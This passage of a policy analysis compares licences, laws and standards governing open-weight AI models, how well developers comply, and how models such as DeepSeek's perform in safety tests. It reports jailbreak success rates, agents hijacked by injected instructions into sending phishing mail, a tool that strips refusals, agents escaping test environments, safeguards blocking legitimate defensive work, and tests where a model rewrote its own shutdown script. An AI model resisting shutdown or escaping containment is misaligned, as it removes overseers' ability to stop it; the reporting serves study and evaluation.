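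The standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, groups 31 risks under five headings: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical information. A provider must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks. It must also have a bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another of at least 500 it should not refuse.

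| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| General questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row limits over-refusal. Many questions in that bank concern Chinese politics, history and culture, so the model has to discuss these subjects without producing prohibited content.

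The thresholds are less exact than they look, because with 300 questions, chance can move a measured refusal rate near 95% by about 2.5 points in either direction. A model that would refuse 93% of such questions in the long run would pass about one time in ten. The provider also writes the questions itself and can train the model on similar ones.

The "T" in the standard's name marks it as recommended, not mandatory. It still affects providers because services able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch, and assessors use the standard's tests. Hacking is not among the standard's 31 risks. The refusal test covers only the risks under the first two headings, so a request for attack code would fall within the test only if the provider placed it under a general item for other illegal content. A 2024 technical document that preceded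 the standard told providers to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but it set no pass rate for them.

### One demand in eight texts

The differences are easiest to see for a single demand, that a model should not help with a cyberattack.

| Text | Wording that bears on a cyberattack | Whom it binds | How someone would recognise a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience OpenRAIL-M | Bans illegal use in general | Users, hosts and redistributors | An investigator traces an illegal act to the model |
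| BigCode OpenRAIL-M | Bans generating malware or content meant to harm electronic systems | Users, hosts and redistributors | An investigator traces malware to the model |
| Llama 4 policy (Meta) | Bans creating malicious code, impairing computer systems and removing safety measures | Users of Llama 4 | Someone reports misuse to Meta or finds an altered copy online |
| MIT and Apache 2.0 | None | Nobody | Not applicable |
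| Hugging Face content policy | Bans content for gaining unauthorised access or generating malicious code | Uploaders | A scan finds an infected file, or staff judge that a model's purpose is malicious |
| EU AI Act | Requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks; the voluntary code includes cyber offence | Developers of systemic-risk models | The regulator finds inadequate tests, mitigations or incident reports |
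| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Require plans for catastrophic risks, including major cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | The state finds missing documents, an unreported incident or a broken promise |
| *Interim Measures* and GB/T 45654-2025 | Ban illegal content in general; no test category for hacking | Public services in mainland China | Illegal output comes to light, or test results miss a threshold |

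None of these texts sets a limit on how often a model may comply with hacking requests. The licences come closest to naming the harm, but to enforce them a licensor would have to learn what happened on someone else's computer. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations, which depends on someone seeing a violation and reporting it. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it examined published their usage rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

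California's SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk when the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and the incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That part of the definition doesn't cover a criminal who directs a model step by step. Ordinary computer-crime law applies to the criminal, as it does in Europe and China, but it doesn't require the developer to make the model refuse.

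Neither Meta's licence nor BigCode's defines authorised security testing, although it is the most common legitimate reason for asking a model to attack something. Meta's licence bans creating malware, with no exception for a security team that writes a harmless sample to test its own defences. BigCode's clause refers to the purpose of harming electronic systems, which gives such a team a better argument that its work is allowed.

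### Do laws regulate documents or behaviour?

European and American laws on general-purpose AI models largely regulate paperwork rather than behaviour. The EU AI Act's four basic duties all concern documents or policies. The Act also sets duties for systemic-risk models, of which evaluation, incident reporting and security are procedures. The duty to mitigate risks does concern behaviour, but the Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

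SB 53 affects behaviour indirectly, because a large developer can be penalised for breaking its own published framework. If a company promised to withhold any model that failed a particular hacking test, that promise would become a legal obligation, whereas a promise only to consider the results would commit it to almost nothing. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, although a framework that was too vague might fail the separate requirement to describe thresholds and mitigations.

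There are exceptions outside the rules for general-purpose models. The EU Act prohibits systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The Chinese standard is the clearest exception, since a regulator can check a model's answers against a numerical threshold. But its tests mainly concern political and social content, so they provide little evidence of whether the model would help an attacker.

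Legislators have good reasons to require procedures rather than test results. A fixed test becomes outdated as models improve, developers can train for it, and parliaments have no agreed figure for how often a model may help with a cyberattack. However, a developer can complete every required document and still release a model that helps with hacking. If someone later changes the weights of an open-weight model, the original developer still complies with the documentation rule, but the published risk report has no effect on what the modified copy does.

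### What each source does better

Supporters of community rules point to speed and expertise. BigScience published its licence in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, and BigCode added the malware clause the following year. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025. Governments can also move quickly, though, when a ministry can act without a parliament. China published a draft of its *Interim Measures* in April 2023 and put the final version into force that August. Governments can also bring in independent experts, as the EU did to draft its code of practice.

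A better argument for community rules is that they apply across borders. A licence binds users in any country, and Hugging Face can apply its policy to any uploader. Cerqueira Da Costa argues that the EU has little leverage over a foreign developer that gives its model away, because the developer has no European revenue to lose and cannot withdraw the copies. He names DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi as examples. The argument is weaker for Qwen, since its owner, Alibaba, sells cloud services in Europe. State rules can also shape licences. Meta's terms, for example, give individuals and companies based in the EU no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models. Cerqueira Da Costa attributes this to the cost of complying with EU data protection law, and points out that Europeans can easily get the models elsewhere.

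Governments have a stronger claim to legitimacy than licence drafters, at least where voters can replace them. A legislature has to debate a ban in public, and courts can review how officials apply it. The drafters of a licence answer to nobody outside their project or company. Meta, for example, could ban military use for everyone and then exempt its own government's contractors without consulting others who had accepted its terms.

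Neither community-set nor government-set rules are clearly more precise. BigCode's malware clause is more specific about cyberattacks than any of the state rules, but China's pass rates define success more specifically than any licence does. Governments can require providers to run tests and hand over the results, so state rules can be precise in a way that licences rarely are.

The clearest advantage of state rules is the power to penalise. A licensor has to find the offender, pay for a lawsuit and persuade a court that the licence is binding. That last step is uncertain for model weights, because an automated process produces them and courts have not settled whether copyright protects them. Without copyright, the licensor must rely on contract, and someone who got the file from a friend may never have agreed to one, whereas a statute applies without anyone's agreement.

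## Getting developers to follow the rule

Governments can fine developers and licensors mostly cannot, but this matters only if it changes how developers behave. Nobody has directly measured how well developers follow the rules in the previous section. Researchers have instead counted related things, such as how many developers run recommended safety tests and how many software projects keep a model's licence terms, and these counts are mostly low. There is hardly anything to count yet for the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, because enforcement has only just begun.

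### Safety testing of open-weight models

Few developers publish evidence that they tested for the particular risks of releasing weights. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, written for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. They argue that most existing tests suit closed models and propose practices for open-weight ones. Only one family met practices 1 to 4, and most met none.

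Paskov and colleagues published their practices in May 2026, after the releases they reviewed, so nobody had agreed to follow them and the other developers didn't break a rule. The review also counts each model family once, however many users it has. Still, only one family in 37 met the standard, and more probably would have if the open-source community already had a strong norm of testing for tampering.

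The best-documented case of such testing is OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning (training the model to be harmful in order to see what an attacker could achieve) before release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine (*gpt-oss methodology review*, 2025). METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly dealt with all six that it considered most urgent. In one of these, METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures. ProtocolQA weighed heavily in whether OpenAI would class the model as highly capable, and therefore more dangerous, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which the model had not exceeded the baseline.

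OpenAI also delayed the release, citing safety concerns. Özcan and colleagues think this may set a precedent, but they note that OpenAI used its own framework without external oversight. METR could advise, but OpenAI decided which advice to take. The episode is evidence about only one company's policy, and policies differ widely between companies. A 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank where Özcan and colleagues work, found robust protocols at some companies and no structured safety framework at others. Mistral, for example, had published a framework for moderating users' inputs but no further testing of its models' capabilities.

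The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) found no tamper-resistant safeguards to protect against fine-tuning in the weights released by Meta, xAI, Z.ai or Alibaba. It distinguishes Z.ai, which released a frontier model, from xAI and Alibaba, which released weaker models and kept their best weights private. No major licence or statute requires tamper resistance, so these companies were not breaking a rule.

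### How licence restrictions disappear

BigScience's and Meta's licences require people who distribute a model to pass its restrictions on. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, studied what happens to such terms when programmers build software with a model. They took the 9,112 Hugging Face models with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for Python files that named them. They then used a program to check that the code ran the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 6,999 models in about 136,000 software projects, and they compared the models' licences with those of the projects.

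Researchers found a conflict with the model's licence in 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a project. In 84.9% of the conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, which usually restricts use, and the project had a permissive one such as MIT. Only 0.4% of projects that used models with AI-specific licences kept a licence of that type.

The 35.5% depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Under the rules of an earlier study the figure is 1.1%, and under those of an EU licensing tool it is 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues fairly object that the older rules miss restrictions specific to AI, but their own rules may count too many conflicts. Many projects contain only code that downloads the model when someone runs it, and a programmer who shares that code doesn't necessarily distribute the model. The study also checked licence files rather than conduct, so a project that dropped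 Meta's terms may never have done anything those terms forbid.

Developers omit even the simplest licence terms almost as often. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) audited permissive licences, which require little more than a copyright notice, across 124,278 chains leading from a dataset through a model to an application. Only 3.2% of the models labelled with such a licence included both the full licence text and the copyright notice. Among the models that did, only 5.75% of links to applications preserved the notice. Developers who omit a short notice this often are probably careless about licences in general rather than opposed to safety restrictions.

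The drift towards permissive licences that Laufer and colleagues found among fine-tuned models is fairly regular. They ordered the licences on Hugging Face so that 84% of changes go from an earlier licence to a later one. Seven of the first eight licences in that order are restrictive ones from the Llama, Gemma and OpenRAIL groups.

### Has anyone enforced a use restriction?

No one is publicly known to have sued over a breach of a safety restriction in an open-weight model's licence. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) noted that courts had not tested these clauses, although 12.1% of licensed models on Hugging Face carried them. They attribute part of the problem to the difficulty of detecting breaches. Software companies can scan a product for someone else's code, but a scan doesn't show whether a user asked a model to write malware.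 Hidden marks in a model or its output might help trace a breach to the model, though somebody would still have to find the harmful output.

Meta may have come closest to enforcing its terms. Heretic is a free program that removes refusals from open-weight models. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reposts a statement by the project, which says that a firm representing Meta sent it a legal notice and that it took down all its modified copies of Llama. This is weak evidence, because it is one side's account on a minor website. If it is accurate, a legal threat was enough to get the copies taken down. The licence gives Meta a basis for such threats. Under the text in ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, Meta can end the agreement with anyone who breaches it, and they must then delete the model. Meta could send Heretic a notice because the project had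 a public name and known repositories, but it could not send one to everyone who had already downloaded the copies.

Licensors do sue when they know the other party and have money at stake. Fastcase, a legal research company, licensed data to Alexi and later objected to Alexi's use of it in a generative AI product. Alexi denied any breach, and Fastcase ended the licence and sued, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025). Fastcase had an agreement with an identifiable customer that wanted the relationship to continue. The publisher of an open-weight model has no such leverage over a stranger who already has the file.

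### Promises to governments

Developers have a mixed record of keeping promises to governments when breaking them carries no legal penalty. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House drew up in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was slightly above half. On the commitment to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

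Wang and colleagues scored only what companies had disclosed. A company may guard its weights well but say little about how, since the details could help a thief, so some of the zeros may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than poor security. Even so, the scores show that outsiders can't always check whether a company has kept a public promise to a government.

The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, but it is backed by a statute. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included none of the leading Chinese developers. The companies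 behind most open-weight downloads had therefore not signed, although the Act applies to them in Europe either way. Signing is also weak evidence of adherence, because a company can sign and then do little.

### The EU's first four months of enforcement

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their developers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

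The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked recipients, including developers of some of the most advanced models, about security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the Office. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests, and stresses that a request is not a finding of breach.

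The second set is the closest thing so far to a count of compliance with the Act. The duty to publish a summary began in August 2025 and applies to open-weight developers too, yet a year later more than 30 companies had not visibly met it. Some may still have had time, because developers have until August 2027 for models that were on the market before the duty began. Calculating an adherence rate would also require the number of companies that did publish.

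On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, that had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' services. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the companies had filed incident reports as the Act requires, but that the Commission still wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had taken place in Europe. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and she said that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

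This is a more serious weakness than the lack of fines, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing these models on systems they controlled. A developer of an open-weight model would know even less about an incident on a stranger's machine.

As of early December, no fine against a developer of a general-purpose model was publicly known. Virkkunen told ECO that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow. According to Mondaq, if the answers are inadequate, the Office can itself evaluate the model.

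### California's first year

California has published even less about compliance with SB 53. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymised summaries from January 2027. Until then, outsiders can check little beyond the frameworks and release reports that companies publish.

Even a developer's own safety framework can be hard to enforce when its wording is unclear. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking. According to Fortune, the company replied that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

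Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Virkkunen said in November that several American states were investigating AI incidents, but did not say under which laws.

### Why a developer might comply

A company may follow a rule to protect its reputation, but only if others can see whether it complies. This may partly explain the low scores Wang and colleagues found for weight security, because customers rarely learn how a company guards its servers. Some companies will also accept criticism. Meta openly refused the EU code, so it presumably expected the damage to its reputation to be bearable.

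Hubs and business customers can make compliance a condition of access. Hugging Face could require a safety report before listing a powerful model, and a bank could demand test results before signing a contract. Checking the paperwork, at least, could be easy. Jewitt and colleagues built a program that suggested a compatible licence for 86.4% of the licence conflicts between models and applications, so a hub or code-sharing site could warn users before they publish. But a correct licence does not make a model safer, and a developer rejected by one hub can use another.

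Fines work differently, because their effect depends on both their size and the chance of having to pay. Suppose a safety measure costs €10 million, and a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion faces the maximum EU fine of €300 million for omitting it. On financial grounds alone, the developer should comply if it thinks the chance of that fine is above one in 30. A single $1 million penalty in California, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, would not justify spending that much on the measure even if the penalty were certain. Companies have other reasons to avoid a public penalty, but a fine of that size gives them little financial reason to comply.

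The threat of a law can also change companies' behaviour, if they hope that good conduct will make the law unnecessary. But they can try to remove that threat instead. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, attributes the exclusion of open-weight models from the White House's voluntary review partly to a campaign led by the Little Tech Association and Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models itself.

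### Evidence from older industries

The best-known test of self-regulation without penalties comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association, hoping to restore public trust, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Members had to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities, but there were no explicit sanctions for breaking them.

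*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies. The comparison was possible because federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not they belonged to the programme. The study found no evidence that Responsible Care had made members improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that pollution from members' plants, weighted by toxicity, rose about 16% relative to that of similar plants outside the programme.

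Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies keep such promises. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, or if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

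The apparent conflict between the findings on threats and surveillance probably arises because facilities that volunteer are more willing to change, while those that promise under direct pressure may only want the pressure to stop. If so, regular inspection helps, but a promise is less likely to lead to change when a regulator gets it by threatening a particular company.

These results probably apply best to companies that run closed models or host open ones, because they have offices, customers and servers that a regulator can inspect repeatedly. The findings suggest that voluntary codes will have little effect on these companies without inspection, and the least effect on those that already neglect safety.

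The chemical industry's enforcement methods carry over less well to publishers of open weights. Responsible Care had a list of members and an association that could have introduced penalties and later added outside certification. The open-source community has no membership list, and only the hubs that host models can exclude anyone. An inspector could return to a chemical plant every year and order it to cut emissions, but a developer makes its main safety decision about an open-weight model before release, and it can't reverse the release. Many leading publishers are also in China, out of reach of European and American inspectors.

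AI also has no equivalent of the emissions reports that made King and Lenox's comparison possible. Nobody publishes comparable safety records for signatories and non-signatories of the EU code. Even with such records, researchers would have to account for companies choosing whether to sign. The pollution studies had the same problem, since researchers used statistical adjustments but could not assign companies to a programme at random.

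### Is it too early to judge the laws?

The absence of fines over four months is weak evidence about whether the EU Act works, because there would be no fines if every developer complied or if the regulator never looked. Enforcement of the EU's data protection regulation also took time. The regulation applied from May 2018, and France issued the first large fine under it eight months later, against Google for €50 million. Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, which nobody could have predicted from the regulation's first few months.

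Licences can't be defended as easily on the grounds that they are new. BigScience published its use restrictions in 2022, and no lawsuit over such terms is known four years later. Courts may have had few chances to rule on them because licensors rarely discover breaches, but that is a weakness in the rule itself.

More time won't solve all the laws' problems either. Regulators will still depend on companies to notice incidents, and will still struggle to collect fines from a foreign developer with no business in Europe. Political support also matters, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

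A better test will be possible from August 2027, when the extra time for older models ends. Researchers could then list the general-purpose models on the European market and count how many have a published training summary. This would give them a real adherence rate, which they could compare between open-weight and closed developers, and between Chinese companies and European and American ones. The rate would only measure compliance with a documentation rule.

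## What released models do when tested

Most language models refuse most openly harmful requests, so most HELM Safety tests show little difference between developers. The differences are much larger when testers use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Evaluators have paid particular attention to DeepSeek's models, which they tested with the original weights.

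### The American government's test of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Of the American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

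CAISI also tested how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent by slipping it instructions that conflict with the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than those running on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

Publishing the weights does not by itself explain these results. In the same evaluation, the open-weight model gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The institute, an American think tank, suggests that China may have deliberately made its models easy to jailbreak. But CAISI's tests provide no evidence of intent, and a company that spent little on safety training could get the same scores.

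The 86-point gap on jailbreaks may also exaggerate the difference between the models themselves, because service safeguards may have blocked some requests to the closed models. Comparing DeepSeek's models with gpt-oss alone would largely avoid this problem, but NIST gives only a combined jailbreak figure for the American reference models.

The evaluation had a political purpose too. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in the announcement that "American AI dominates". CAISI might therefore have favoured tests that make Chinese models look bad, but other evaluators, including one that DeepSeek paid, have since found similar weaknesses.

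### DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 2026

CAISI evaluated the next major DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026, and reported on its capability and cost but not its safeguards. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, the same as the small GPT-5.4 mini, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. Weak safeguards matter more in a more capable model, because a jailbroken model can only help with tasks it is able to do.

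DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with models released only two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the scores and included some that were not public, and the model did worse on them. Chinese providers could similarly make their models look safer than they are, because the national standard lets them write their own test questions.

FAR.AI, an American research group, tested V4 Pro's safeguards soon after the model's release. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested, including cyberattacks, terrorism and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A public jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on V4 Pro, so DeepSeek either had not trained the new model against a known attack or had tried and failed.

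In August DeepSeek released an updated version, V4 Pro 0813, and paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to test it. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares this version with the April version, two other Chinese open-weight models (Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3) and OpenAI's closed GPT 5.6 Sol. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which a model resists its operator's attempts to direct or stop it.

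The August version was much safer than its predecessor, but jailbreaks that the testers adapted during testing still reduced its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails to the service recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain on biological risks.

V4 Pro's safety relative to the other models varied with the topic and the guardrails. With guardrails on, its overall safety performance was as good as or better than that of comparable open-weight models. It remained clearly worse than the others at declining to persuade people on harmful topics, despite a large improvement since April. Al Hasan and Biswas found a less visible difference between the Llama and Qwen families of open-weight models.

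Concordia AI had some reason to favour DeepSeek. Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI* reports that Concordia has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei. However, Concordia and DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not change or block the findings. The poor results under attack are more believable because both a firm with these ties and an American agency reported them. The testers used different attacks and scoring on different versions, so comparing their percentages does not show how much DeepSeek improved between R1-0528 and V4 Pro.

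Models that refuse less can be more useful to cybersecurity defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack, according to the Manhattan Institute. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own servers. A test that counts only harmful answers would not show that stricter safeguards can also block legitimate requests like these.

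### Political content in Chinese models

If Chinese regulation makes models more consistent, the effect should be clearest on political content, which Chinese rules cover in most detail. There is good evidence of a political slant in DeepSeek's weights as well as in its own service. NIST reports that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The Manhattan Institute says this happened even with weights from Hugging Face and in English. An American company that hosts DeepSeek's weights may therefore give its customers the same slant.

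We cannot infer from a ratio of four to one how consistent the behaviour is. The DeepSeek models could have repeated these narratives in 4% of answers and the American models in 1%, or the rates could have been 80% and 20%. The measure also depends on an American agency's judgement of which claims are misleading, although some of those claims are probably easy to check.

Political subjects can also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that mentioning subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws (a flaw rate of 20%, for example, would rise to 30%). California Insider reports that the researchers tested the raw model that anyone can download, and that it sometimes refused such requests. The model may have learned negative associations with these subjects that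 made its code worse, but the result does not show that anyone intended this.

Some models' behaviour also seems to depend on who the user is. The Manhattan Institute cites a June 2026 report by Booz Allen, an American contractor, in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. The vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. A useful check would be to tell American models that the user works for the Chinese government, because irrelevant details in a prompt can change any model's output.

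A better way to isolate the effect of politics is to compare prompts that differ only in whether they mention China. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a study by CTGT, an AI start-up, that used 152 such pairs. AI models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judged the answers. The study mainly examined a modified, less censored copy of a model, and it covered only one pairing of models. It also left out prompts that might trigger general safety rules, so it cannot show whether the same model handles political questions more consistently than dangerous ones.

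Chinese chat services add their own filters. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) describes Chinese regulation of domestically hosted AI services as unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring, and writes that models also have some political discipline built into their weights at release. This training presumably helps a company run its public service in China. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the results of the training but not the service's filters.

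### The same models on dangerous requests

CAISI's results suggest that DeepSeek's models had a lasting political slant but almost no resistance to jailbreaks on malicious requests. This pattern fits what China's rules test. The national standard's refusal test covers only violations of "core socialist values" and discrimination, and neither the standard nor the technical document that preceded it set a pass rate for refusing to help with hacking.

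Terrorism does not fit the pattern as well. China's *Interim Measures* forbid content that promotes terrorism, extremism or violence, yet FAR.AI's attackers got past V4 Pro's safeguards on terrorism about as easily as on cyberattacks. DeepSeek may have trained the model mainly against promoting terrorism, not against helping someone plan an attack. The provider's own questions may also have been much easier to refuse than a jailbreak.

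Different test methods also weaken the comparison between political and dangerous requests. The worst results on dangerous requests come from jailbreaks, while CrowdStrike and CTGT tested how models respond to prompts that mention a political subject. Jailbreaks might also defeat a model's political training. If they did, regulation would have made models consistent only for users who don't try to jailbreak them, and much of the apparent difference between topics would come from the test methods.

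Regulation has therefore probably made political behaviour more common in Chinese models. There is much less evidence that it has made this behaviour reliable under attack, and none that it has made the models reliably refuse to help with crimes.

### Other explanations for the difference

The national standard's legal effect cannot explain CAISI's DeepSeek results, because CAISI published them at the end of September 2025, about a month before the standard came into force. The *Interim Measures*, in force since August 2023, and the earlier technical document could explain them. DeepSeek may also have prepared for the standard before it took effect.

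The improvement in DeepSeek's V4 Pro seems to come from the company's own choices. DeepSeek released both the April and August versions after the standard was in force, yet the August version was much safer. The standard therefore does not explain the improvement, unless officials began to enforce it differently between the two releases. DeepSeek may have responded to criticism such as FAR.AI's, or it may have had more time to work on safety.

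The American models also did well on jailbreaks, though no state rule required it. OpenAI and Anthropic released the models CAISI tested before SB 53 took effect and before the EU could fine developers of general-purpose models. The models' 8% result is mainly evidence about company policy, possibly influenced by laws the companies expected. Strong safeguards evidently don't require a state rule, but these results don't show whether one would make weaker developers improve.

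Training data could explain part of the political behaviour. Much of the Chinese text available online has passed through censorship, so a model that learns from it may repeat official accounts even if nobody deliberately trains it to. The slant in English is only weak evidence against this explanation, because models can carry what they learn in one language over to another. A tester could check by training two copies of a non-Chinese model, one with a large amount of Chinese web text and one without, and asking both the same political questions.

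A shortage of money probably doesn't explain weak resistance to jailbreaks. Safety training does take staff and computing power, and Webster notes that limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve users while also training their next models. But DeepSeek managed a large improvement in four months, and trying an old public jailbreak on a new model costs very little.

Company and government priorities are a more likely cause. DeepSeek competes on capability and price, and a business customer with ordinary tasks may never notice how the model responds to a jailbreak. Webster argues that the Chinese government could have stopped companies from releasing weights, so officials evidently did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could change their minds. This explanation overlaps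 with regulation, since a government's rules partly reflect its priorities.

Chinese institutions do study more dangerous requests. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses seven areas, including cyber offence and biological and chemical risks. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risk and "yellow lines" for early warning. Companies have also begun to use outside testers. Tencent worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test its Hy4 model before release, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026). These efforts do not have the legal role of the national standard's tests.

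These studies cannshow how much of the difference regulation caused. A better study would measure the gap between responses to political and dangerous requests in both Chinese and non-Chinese models, using plain and jailbroken prompts, and could repeat the comparison on older weights. Z.ai started releasing its GLM series in March 2021, according to CAISI, so its early open-weight models could provide a baseline from before the *Interim Measures*, though an imperfect one because China already censored the internet.

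### Shutdown with and without guardrails

The effect of guardrails is easier to isolate, because a tester can switch them on and off while the weights stay the same. Concordia AI did this when it tested whether V4 Pro 0813 would interfere with its own shutdown. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the model worked in an environment with a script to switch it off once it finished a task. In one run, the model rewrote the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working.

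Fangcun AI, another Beijing safety company, ran a related test on a newer and smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. Fangcun AI received no funding from DeepSeek and used DeepSeek's public service, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. It told the model that it was about to be shut down, and in some runs also told it explicitly to allow the shutdown.

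| Tester | Model | Condition | Model disabled its shutdown software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | V4 Pro 0813 | No guardrails | 40% of relevant cases |
| Concordia AI | V4 Pro 0813 | With guardrails | 12% of relevant cases |
| Fangcun AI | V4.1 Flash-1017 | Warned of shutdown | 39% of tests |
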